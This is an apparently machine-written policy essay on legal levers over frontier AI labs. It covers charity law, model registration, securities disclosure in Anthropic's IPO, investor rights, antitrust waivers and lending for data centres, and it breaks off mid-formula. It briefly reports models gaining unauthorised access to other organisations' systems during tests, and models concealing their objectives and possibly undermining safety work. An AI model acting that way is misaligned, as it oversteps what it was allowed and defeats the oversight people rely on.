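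California wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation and surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it is also seeking court orders, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together in penalties. If it instead counted every customer whom OpenAI misled, the total would be far larger. An order to change how OpenAI trains and tests its models would matter more than either sum. No court had ruled on the claims by late November.

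### Labs that were never charities

Charity law protects assets that people have committed to a charitable purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit held such assets, so the attorneys general could object if it tried to give them up on poor terms. Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines all began as companies with shareholders. They can rewrite their charters or abolish a safety committee without asking an attorney general, as long as they follow company law and their own rules. Becoming a Delaware public benefit corporation doesn't change this. California uses the same name for a type of nonprofit that its attorney general does supervise, which causes some confusion.

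Public officials can still investigate an ordinary company under general laws. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026 over possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. But those laws don't let the agency review a lab's structure in advance. Founders who watched OpenAI negotiate for a year also have a strong reason to avoid the nonprofit form, so the attorneys general may never get the same opportunity with another large lab.

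A private lawsuit over OpenAI's mission has not settled what a charity's managers may do. Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, asked a federal court to remove Altman and reverse the 2025 restructuring. On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. Because of that finding, jurors never considered whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

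International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that the cut-off dates for Musk's three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022. All of them came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the time limit began to run before most people had any idea what the lab would be worth. Musk said he would appeal. Unless he succeeds, enforcement of OpenAI's mission will depend largely on the two attorneys general.

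A state could also attach conditions to a company form. Delaware has drafted a bill for companies run by AI agents, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). Approved companies would join a thirty-month trial with a state regulator. The bill, which is not aimed at labs, would protect the companies' owners from some liability. Frank Burns, a state legislator, fears that this protection will encourage the use of riskier models, and sees the plan as a way for the state to earn more from incorporations. A state with that interest is unlikely to impose strict conditions on labs, and founders who disliked such conditions could incorporate in Nevada or Texas.

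### Registering developers and models

A registration duty could apply to every lab, whatever its legal form. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues for a national register of frontier models, which Hadfield first proposed with two colleagues in 2023. Before deploying such a model, a developer would have to disclose the model's size, training compute and data, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. The developer would not have to meet any safety standard. Only the government would see the information, and officials would use it to write better rules.

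Hadfield would also penalise businesses that bought access to an unregistered model, much as the law already penalises employers who fail to check that a worker is allowed to work in the country. Customers would then enforce the rule, even against foreign developers. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could quickly cut off the model's sales by suspending its registration.

Hadfield writes that the United States has no registration regime specific to AI. New York's register of large developers will soon be a partial exception.

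Hadfield's register would come too late to control the founding of a lab, because a lab would have to register only if it intended to deploy a model. Safe Superintelligence could raise billions and train a model without registering, and it would have no customers to check whether it had registered. Legislators could instead require a lab to register once it raised $500 million or reserved enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Cloud providers and lenders could check registration, since a lab needs them long before it has customers. The first entry would list the lab's owners, managers, planned compute and security measures, and the lab would add test results once it had a model.

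Registration would give a regulator the early notice that most existing laws don't provide. The power to suspend a registration is more contentious. If officials could suspend a lab before training, registration would work much like a licence, and legislators would have to decide what grounds justified suspension. They could avoid that dispute at first by creating the register without the power to suspend. The government would also have to hire people who understand what the labs submit, and protect the valuable secrets in those submissions from theft.

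## Securities law and the power of investors

A register of labs would need a new law, but most American start-ups already notify the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) soon after they raise money. A company that sells shares in the United States must register the sale with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. Stand-alone labs have relied heavily on exemptions, and Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion before the public could read a prospectus.

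### Raising billions without a prospectus

Start-ups usually rely on Rule 506(b), part of the SEC's Regulation D, which lets a company raise any amount from any number of accredited investors if it doesn't advertise the sale. Most institutions with more than $5 million in assets qualify, as do people with an income above $200,000 or more than $1 million in wealth excluding their home. The SEC exempts these sales on the theory that such investors can ask their own questions and afford a loss. That theory doesn't address the harm a dangerous model might do to people outside the deal.

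The company must send the SEC a brief notice, called Form D, within 15 days after the first sale. The company lists its directors and executives, the size of the offering, the amount sold so far and the number of investors. It doesn't have to name the investors, attach accounts or explain how it will spend the money, apart from any payments to its own managers. The SEC can't tell from the form how much compute a lab plans to buy, or whether any investor asked about safety. Suppose a lab raises $2 billion on 1 March and starts the hypothetical 35-day run the next day. The lab must file the form by 16 March, two weeks into the training, and doesn't have to mention the run.

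The SEC can still punish fraud in a private sale. In April 2025 it sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, for raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that contractors in fact made by hand. It could likewise sue a lab that lied to investors about its safety work, but not one that truthfully told them it would do none.

A private company must start reporting publicly once it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders or 500 who are not accredited investors. Employees paid in shares don't count towards either number, and a fund that pools many people's money usually counts as one shareholder. A lab can therefore stay private for years. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027.

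### What the SEC reviews

When a company sells shares to the public, SEC staff read its prospectus and send comments until they consider the disclosure adequate. They do not judge whether the business is a good investment or ought to exist. Every prospectus must carry a notice that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares.

Some American states used to go further and block sales of shares that officials thought too risky. In 1980, Massachusetts barred the sale of Apple's first public shares in the state for this reason. Congress ended this kind of review for nationally listed shares in 1996. The reviews protected investors from bad investments but did not protect people whom a company's products might harm.

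The SEC has some control over when a company can sell shares to the public. In practice a company needs SEC staff to declare its registration effective on the day it wants to sell, and the statute tells the SEC to consider the "public interest" when deciding. In 2012 the investment firm Carlyle dropped a plan to make its shareholders use arbitration instead of the courts, after SEC staff objected. The SEC gave up its policy of objecting to such plans in 2025. It would probably lose in court if it delayed a lab's listing because the lab's models were dangerous. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that "public interest" in a regulatory statute refers to that statute's own purposes, and the main purpose of securities law is to protect investors.

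### Anthropic's filing of October 2026

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*). The public version appeared on 26 October. SEC staff therefore had almost five months to review the document, while the public had 23 days before Anthropic set its IPO price.

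Risks took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* compared an earlier draft of the filing with the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June. Risks took up about 80 of 261 pages in Anthropic's draft and about 38 of 277 in SpaceX's prospectus.

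*Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that bears more directly on training. Claude models increasingly perform safety research as well as coding, so a misaligned model could undermine the safety work on its successors. Models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic said its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

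Little of this was new to people who followed the company. Amodei had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and Anthropic had disclosed the break-ins during the summer. The filing added more about money and control. Before it appeared, PitchBook's analysts (2026) could not tell whether the founders would have special voting shares or whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its role.

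The prospectus was less informative about what Anthropic does to reduce the danger. It gave no figure for safety spending, although Anthropic had said separately that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute in a sample week in July. The blogger thezvi thought the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also took Anthropic to be telling investors that it would lose to rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. An AI regulator would want to know how Anthropic plans to do that safely, but the SEC asks only whether investors have the facts that matter to them.

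The warnings did not stop the sale. Investors ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer, and Anthropic raised its price to $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The sale raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to its co-founders, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. On the eve of trading, about 80 researchers, executives and academics called Anthropic reckless, The National reported. The shares closed the next day at $97, 17% above the offer price. Investors might have paid more without the warnings, but any discount was too small to affect Anthropic's plans.

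The risk that AI kills everyone gives investors no financial reason to pay less for Anthropic in particular. As thezvi observes, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case. So would shares in a supermarket, so an investor cannot escape the risk by buying something else. A smaller disaster that left courts and markets working should affect Anthropic's price more, because victims could sue. Anthropic warned that insurers might be unable to cover such a disaster.

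Anthropic's disclosures to investors may have given its board more freedom to be careful. The company warned that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It also asked buyers "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms", as quoted by Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*. Investors who bought shares after those warnings can hardly claim that a pause surprised them.

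### What listing adds

A listed company normally reports its results every quarter, though Trump has called for a change to every six months. It must also announce certain events within four business days, including any cyberattack on its systems that it judges material. An attack is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and the theft of a frontier model's weights would very likely qualify. The rule might not apply if the company's own model broke into someone else's systems, and the company would not normally have to announce the start of a large training run.

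Liability for misstatements is a much stronger sanction. People who bought in the share sale can sue Anthropic over a material falsehood or omission in its registration documents without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. Directors and underwriters are liable too, unless they investigated with reasonable care. Buyers cannot recover more than the offer price, so the theoretical maximum is about $81.3 billion, and a defendant pays less if it shows that the shares fell for other reasons. California can seek at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53, the state law that governs Anthropic's safety work, so the company now has far more to lose from describing that work falsely than from breaking the law.

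The State of AI, a website, argues that this liability makes a warning in a prospectus more serious than the same warning in an interview. It does make the warning more formal, but a company reduces its legal risk by listing every danger it can think of, because buyers can't easily complain about a danger they knew of. The federal appeals court for California and nearby states set a useful limit in 2023, when it ruled in a case against Facebook that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. A lab whose models have broken into other companies' systems therefore has a good reason to report the break-ins as facts, as Anthropic did.

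Shareholders in a listed company can also put proposals to a vote. Under thresholds set in 2020, which the SEC has since planned to revise, someone who has held $25,000 of shares for a year can submit one. A buyer in Anthropic's sale would need 302 shares at the offer price and could first qualify in November 2027. Most proposals are advisory, but they can embarrass managers. In 2024, about 37% of the votes at Apple supported a request for a report on its use of AI.

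Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes on shareholder proposals generally, so they could defeat a proposal that every public shareholder supported, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Their majority lapses only after the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row and a 450-day transition has then passed, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq does not require Anthropic to have an independent committee to nominate directors, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, sits on its nominating committee.

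### What private investors could demand

Investors in a private round can negotiate rights before they pay, and those rights could meet all four conditions of leverage. A contract gives the investor authority and notice of the lab's plans, the lab has agreed to be bound by it, and the investor can withhold money as a sanction. For example, an investor might promise $2 billion in four payments and release the third only after outside experts had tested the lab's security. No regulator described so far has comparable power over a lab's design choices.

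The table sets out the main rights. The limits on founders' control and investors' vetoes come from *When Everyone Wants In*, the law firm Goodwin's account of the most competitive AI deals.

| Investor's right | Possible use before training | Limit at a sought-after lab |
|---|---|---|
| Information | See budgets, compute plans and test results | Often covers finances only |
| Board seat | Question or vote against a training budget | Founders control most seats or votes |
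| Veto | Block a sale, a new share class or a change of purpose | Founders narrow it, for instance to sales at a poor price |
| Staged funding | Hold back a payment until the lab meets a safety condition | Investors may agree to two rounds at once |
| Divestment | Sell the shares in protest | Another investor buys them |

Founders can now reject many of the conditions investors would once have required. Goodwin reports that founders increasingly ask for several protections together, and in earlier funding rounds. They may hold ten votes per share, and their vetoes can cover future fundraising and the hiring or dismissal of executives. Some keep control of board seats after leaving their jobs. Murati's reported veto over her board at Thinking Machines is one such protection.

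Goodwin attributes the change to investors' competition for a small number of companies. Private funds held a record $4.63 trillion of uninvested money in mid-2025. Goodwin gives no data of its own on how common the new terms are and stresses that standard terms still prevail in most of the venture market. But the exceptions include the frontier AI companies discussed here. Anthropic set out to raise $5 billion in 2025 and took $13 billion because demand was so strong, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*.

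Even very large shareholders may have no vote. Amazon and Google own 14.7% and 13.7% of Anthropic, but their shares carry no general voting rights.

Staged funding has influenced a frontier lab at least once, when SoftBank's terms sped up OpenAI's restructuring. But SoftBank wanted a more conventional structure for investors, and the safety conditions came from the attorneys general.

### Whether investors would demand safety

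Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that investors could reward safer labs if they had better information. They propose standard disclosures about AI systems, which investors, insurers, auditors and large customers could all use. They do not claim that markets alone can protect the public. They describe the value of an investment as:

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

The risk-adjusted value (RAV) of a stake is its expected return, E(X), minus λσ(X), where σ(X) is the uncertainty of that return and λ is the investor's dislike of uncertainty. For an investor with a λ of 0.5, a stake with an expected return of $100 million and an uncertainty of $40 million is worth $80 million. A lab that reduced its risks would lower σ(X) and could raise money more cheaply.

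Better disclosure might also help a reckless lab raise money. Tomei and colleagues assume that λ changes when investors know less than the lab does. In one of their illustrations, a given lack of information raises λ by about 65%, which would cut the value of the stake from $80 million to $67 million, and full disclosure would restore it. In the opposite illustration, investors who lack information are too bold and value the stake at $88 million, so disclosure would lower its value. They don't establish which case applies to frontier labs, and Anthropic's sale isn't enough to tell.

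A more basic difficulty is that E(X) includes only the investor's own returns. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion could delay a model for six months, which would cost shareholders $50 billion and cut the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The disaster would destroy the lab and do $20 trillion of damage to everyone else. The delay saves shareholders an expected $5 billion (0.5% × $1 trillion) and everyone else an expected $100 billion (0.5% × $20 trillion). After subtracting the cost of the delay, society as a whole gains $55 billion, but shareholders lose $45 billion. Because they can't lose more than they invested, they have a financial reason to oppose the delay.

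*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer. The largest pension funds and asset managers own shares in nearly every big company, so they would also bear losses outside the lab. Suppose half the damage in the example fell on other listed companies, and a fund owned 1% of those companies and 1% of the lab. The delay would cost the fund $450 million through the lab and save it an expected $500 million elsewhere, so the fund should narrowly favour the delay. A venture fund with most of its money in AI would still oppose it.

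Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors to ask every lab who inside it can stop a project, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. A lab would have to name a person, a date, a number and a stop that someone had used or tested, or admit that nobody had used or tested one. Investors would publish which labs had answered and vote accordingly. Trustees who ignored a publicly known risk could then be accused of neglecting their duty to savers. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have an interest in the idea, but the questions take little effort to ask and are difficult to answer vaguely.

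So far investors have shown little sign of rewarding caution. In October 2024 SaferAI, which rates labs' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after the company loosened its safety policy. A year later it lowered the score again, to 1.7. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell short, and raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion the same month. The newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* sets out this sequence and notes that each step came at a higher valuation. Rapid revenue growth probably explains most of the increase, but the weaker commitments clearly did not keep investors away.

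Tomei and colleagues' main example of investor pressure is BP, whose investors demanded better disclosure and safety after its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. For the worst AI risks, pressure that comes after an accident would be too late. Tomei and colleagues also credit investors with moving BP towards renewable energy, but investors can push a company the other way too. In February 2025, shortly after reports that the activist fund Elliott had bought a large stake, BP cut its planned low-carbon spending by more than $5 billion a year.

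### Whether one refusal matters

An investor who refuses to buy shares has little effect when others are waiting to buy them. Orders for Anthropic's shares reached roughly 5.8 billion, nearly seven times the 825 million it was offering at the time. It eventually sold 980 million, so it could have lost about five sixths of those orders and still sold every share. The true surplus was probably smaller, since investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order. Index funds will also have to buy the shares once Anthropic joins the indexes they follow, whatever their managers think of the warnings.

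Anthropic could also go without new investors for some time. It held $131.7 billion at the end of June and expected to receive about $104.8 billion after fees from the share sale and the private placement. Together these sums are more than three times the $70.7 billion in compute payments due in the twelve months after September.

Selling existing shares has an even weaker effect, because the buyer pays the seller and the lab loses no money. Only if many investors sold would the share price fall enough to make future fundraising and employees' pay more expensive. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021) that divestment campaigns had changed companies' cost of capital too little to affect their investment decisions.

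Investors' refusal might matter more when a lab is new and has no revenue. Safe Superintelligence raised its first billion from a handful of funds, and two or three of them acting together might have won a say over its safety plans. But Goodwin finds that founders of the most sought-after companies now have their greatest bargaining power in that first large round. A fund that insisted on a safety condition would risk losing its place to another fund.

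A law could remove that risk by applying the same condition to every investor. Congress could forbid anyone to put more than $500 million into a lab that had not passed an independent security audit. Investors would then have a reason to check, and the lab could not avoid the audit by choosing a fund with looser requirements, unless that fund was beyond the reach of American law. Rosenbacke and colleagues also expect voluntary funding conditions to bind only the labs willing to accept them, and conclude that lasting control of the most powerful systems will need legislation.

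## Competition authorities and financial supervisors

Competition authorities can already block some investments in a lab, whoever makes them. Bank and insurance supervisors have power over the companies that lend money for data centres. Legislators created these powers to stop companies from gaining too much control over a market and to protect the financial system from losses, and neither aim has much to do with AI safety.

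### When an investment counts as a merger

In the United States, a buyer must notify the FTC and the Justice Department before a large acquisition and then usually wait 30 days. Almost any investment by a cloud company in a frontier lab exceeds the 2026 size threshold of $133.9 million. But the rule exempts purely passive holdings of up to 10%, and it exempts non-voting shares until the holder converts them into voting shares.

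A contract to supply computing isn't an acquisition. If a cloud company pays for shares with cloud credits, the credits count towards the price, but the purchase counts as an acquisition only if the shares carry votes.

A company can take over much of a lab by hiring its staff. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the employees of Inflection, a California lab, and paid for a non-exclusive licence to its models. American merger law doesn't treat employees as assets, and companies usually don't have to notify regulators of a non-exclusive licence. Amazon made a similar deal with the start-up Adept that summer, as did Google with Character.AI.

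The American agencies can still challenge a deal that nobody had to report, even years later, but they may struggle to win. The FTC sued in 2020 over Facebook's 2012 purchase of Instagram and lost in November 2025.

The European Commission can review only deals that give the buyer lasting control, which most minority stakes do not. Seven EU countries asked the Commission to examine Microsoft's deal with Inflection anyway. They withdrew their requests after the Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves.

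British law covers more. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's merger regulator, can review a deal that gives an investor any of three levels of control. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) defines them:

- material influence, the ability to affect the company's policy, for example through a veto or a supply contract the company depends on;
- de facto control, the ability to determine that policy;
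- legal control, through a controlling interest.

An investor can have material influence over a lab without any votes, but the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review the deal only if it is also large enough in the UK. In 2024, either the lab's UK turnover had to exceed £70 million or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service. The CMA has four months to act after the deal closes or becomes public.

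### What the FTC learned about cloud partnerships

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is an unusually detailed official account of what cloud companies get in return for investing in AI developers. In January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to explain their partnerships and hand over internal documents, using a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. FTC staff published the results a year later, with many passages blacked out. They did not assess whether anyone had acted illegally, and they warned that other partnerships might differ from the three they studied.

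Microsoft had by then invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. The labs had promised to spend much of this on their investors' cloud services. Anthropic had reportedly committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested in it. One cloud company noted internally that it risked little, since it could use the equipment itself or rent it to others if the lab ran out of money.

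The partnerships also gave the cloud companies some influence. At least one company had a right to advance notice of important decisions. Another contract effectively prevented a lab from releasing a new model on its own service before its cloud partner could offer it.

Cloud companies learned a great deal about their partner labs' models before those models existed. Some placed engineers inside a lab or received details of its training methods, and one planned to train its own models on a lab's output. Another called its partnership a "crystal ball" that showed what AI infrastructure would be needed years ahead. Regulators rarely learn of a lab's plans so early, and the FTC learned of these only by demanding the documents.

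FTC staff identified three ways that partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs could harm competition. Other labs might struggle to get chips and engineers, the partner labs might find it harder to change suppliers, and the cloud companies might use confidential information to compete with their partners. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the FTC's announcement that the partnerships could "create lock-in". Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chairman, supported only part of the staff's report in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025).

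Ferguson has since said that he is more worried about the labs' suppliers. In August 2026 he called competition among the labs "pretty ferocious" and saw the main risk in monopolies over chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He also thought that competitive models were becoming cheaper to build. That may be true just behind the frontier, but it is hard to reconcile with the $900.9 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC began investigating the labs in 2026 for possible harm to consumers. The investigation does not concern the labs' investors.

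### The British decisions

The CMA examined several deals between large technology companies and AI labs and did not block or change any of them. It found that Microsoft's agreements with the French lab Mistral did not make Mistral dependent enough for Microsoft to influence its policy, according to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*. The table shows four other cases.

| Deal | Decision | Control | Size in the UK | Result |
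|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Microsoft had acquired a business | Large enough | Reviewed and cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Left open | Too small | No power to review |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Turnover too small; market share left open | No power to review |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence, but no de facto control | Left open | No power to review |

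The Inflection decision matters most for hiring deals. The CMA found that Microsoft had gained Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots through the combination of the staff, their know-how and the licence. The law firm Weil calls this a significant expansion of the CMA's powers, though it would not apply to every group of employees who change jobs. According to Linklaters, the CMA cleared the deal because Inflection had little business in the UK. By then the team had worked at Microsoft for about five months.

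Amazon had rights to be consulted on significant business issues at Anthropic. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) never decided whether these rights amounted to material influence, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the companies' combined share of supply was below 25%, as Silicon Republic's *UK competition watchdog closes Amazon-Anthropic probe* reports. Google held non-voting shares and convertible debt in Anthropic, supplied it with computing and advised it on key decisions, according to TechRepublic's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks*. The CMA found no evidence that these arrangements let Google influence Anthropic's policy.

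A test based on a lab's sales in one country is bound to miss investments made in the lab's early years. Parliament partly corrected this in January 2025 by adding a test based mainly on the buyer. A deal can now qualify for review if one company has at least a third of some UK market and more than £350 million of UK turnover, and the other has some connection with the UK. Amazon's investment might well meet this test, but the CMA would still have to show material influence.

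The CMA was too late to review Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, made in 2019. Officials saw no reason to investigate at the time because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. Microsoft later admitted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since that year, but the four-month limit for investigating had long passed. The CMA could then review the partnership only if Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control.

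The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) suspected that Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft offered to hire him and any employees who followed, which may have helped to bring him back. The inquiry took 15 months, and the law firm Macfarlanes points out that the partnership kept changing during it. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in July 2024. In January 2025 it loosened its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with computing, and the CMA relied particularly on this change when it decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

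Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, said that the decision to drop the Microsoft-OpenAI inquiry was not a "clean bill of health" (BBC, *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*). Critics linked the decision to political pressure on the CMA. The government wanted regulators to do more for growth and had replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon UK in January 2025.

An earlier investigation would probably not have slowed OpenAI's training. Microsoft's looser terms made the lab more independent, but they let it pursue Stargate, which began with a plan to invest $100 billion in computing. Measures that help competition can therefore increase the amount of training. A competition authority that blocked an investment would change who pays for a lab's next model, but it would have no reason to assess whether the model was safe.

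### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

Competition law can also prevent labs from agreeing to be careful. American law forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably, and courts treat agreements to limit output as illegal almost automatically. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to train models above a certain size for six months, prosecutors could seek fines and prison sentences, and customers who proved $1 billion of losses could claim $3 billion.

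A safety motive might not protect the labs from antitrust law. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1978 against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public.

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, wrote that the US government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chair Ferguson replied a few days later, speaking only for himself and without naming Anthropic. He said that companies were asking for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of that (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He feared that the combination would protect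 today's leading companies from new rivals. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar objection.

Others thought a waiver unnecessary. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one because OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Antitrust experts noted that American authorities already allow competitors to share cybersecurity information. According to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are also negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models.

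The two sides were partly discussing different things. Labs can probably share test results and warnings under existing law if they don't discuss prices or product plans. A coordinated slowdown would require an agreement on how fast to develop models, which is much riskier. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' later request to Congress and regulators as a broad exemption for such an agreement. Amodei's legal concern was therefore reasonable, but a waiver that addressed it would not be very narrow.

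Ferguson's suspicion also has some basis in past cases. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Labs allowed to agree on safety standards might likewise settle on low ones.

A public body could reduce this danger by supervising the agreement. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to impose his reporting requirement, lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. Officials must approve the agreement and monitor how the companies carry it out. An administration that wanted the labs to slow down could try this without a new law, though a court might question whether a pause in training served national defense. The Trump administration has shown no wish to do so.

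### How lenders finance data centres

Bank supervisors may be able to influence training because much of the money for data centres is borrowed. Anthropic's $63 billion deal with Broadcom is one example. Meta used a similar arrangement in October 2025 for Hyperion, a data centre in Louisiana that costs about $27 billion. Most of the funding comes from bonds. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the project company, while Meta owns 20% and rents the site.

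In a simplified example, a developer sets up a company to build a $10 billion data centre. The developer puts in $2 billion, and the company borrows the other $8 billion from banks. The banks lend because a lab has signed a long lease, and the rent should repay them. Once the data centre is running, the company often sells bonds to insurers and pension funds to repay the banks, which can then lend to another project.

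The $8 billion never appears as borrowing in the lab's accounts. The lab must record the lease as a liability once the lease begins, but that may be years after the lenders committed their money. If the lab fails, the lenders own a building full of ageing chips and must find another tenant, probably when other labs are also in trouble.

### What financial supervisors can require

Supervisors can make banks hold more capital against risky loans, criticise careless lending, and test whether a bank would survive if several labs stopped paying rent.

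Limits on lending to one borrower may matter more. Under international standards, a bank may not lend a group of connected borrowers more than 25% of its Tier 1 (highest-quality) capital. A bank with $200 billion in Tier 1 capital could lend one group $50 billion, enough for six of the $8 billion loans above. Borrowers can count as connected if one gets at least half its income from the other. Supervisors could therefore treat the companies that own one lab's data centres as one group, even though each is legally separate.

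US state regulators base insurers' capital requirements for bonds largely on credit ratings. Since January 2026 their national association has been able to challenge a rating it considers unreasonable. Private credit funds, such as those run by Blackstone, face no comparable capital rules because they lend their investors' money and take no deposits.

The Bank of England gave one of the clearest official warnings in December 2025, when it said that losses on loans could spread through the financial system if AI companies' share prices fell sharply. It cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside financing, mostly debt. The Bank was concerned about the companies' ability to repay and expressed no view on whether their models would be dangerous.

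American policy has moved towards lighter supervision. In December 2025, two of the three main federal bank regulators withdrew their guidance on lending to heavily indebted companies. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury secretary, can place a large non-bank lender under the Federal Reserve's supervision. It made this easier in 2023 but proposed to reverse part of the change in 2026, as Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. The council cannot do this to an AI lab, because a lab is not a financial company.

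### Whether tighter lending would slow training

Higher capital requirements would probably have little effect on training. At the international minimum of 8%, a bank needs $640 million of capital for an $8 billion loan. Suppose supervisors doubled the requirement, and the bank's shareholders expected a return 10 percentage points above what the bank pays on its own borrowing. The extra $640 million would cost the bank $64 million a year. If the bank passed the full amount on to the borrower, the loan's interest rate would rise by 0.8 percentage points, which a lab with more customers than it can serve could easily afford.

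A firm limit on lending to each lab could do more, especially if it also applied to insurers and private funds. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's compute commitments are conditional or can be ended early, so a limit might prevent some of the planned data centres from being built. The effect would still be slow, because existing chips would keep running and a lab could move some of them from serving customers to training.

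Limits on lending would affect some labs more than others. Google can pay for data centres from the profits of its other businesses, while a lab that depends on borrowed money would have to raise more equity or grow more slowly. A lab short of money might also cut its safety research first. Supervisors would relax the limits once the loans looked safe again, regardless of what the labs had learned about controlling their models. A financial crisis could interrupt training far more abruptly than any lending rule, but supervisors are supposed to prevent such crises.

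### Bank rules as a model for labs

Mehta proposes using the methods of bank supervision on AI risk itself. A government coordinator would collect standard reports on the models that labs use internally and require stronger safeguards as the risk grew. One of three measures estimates how much harm a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

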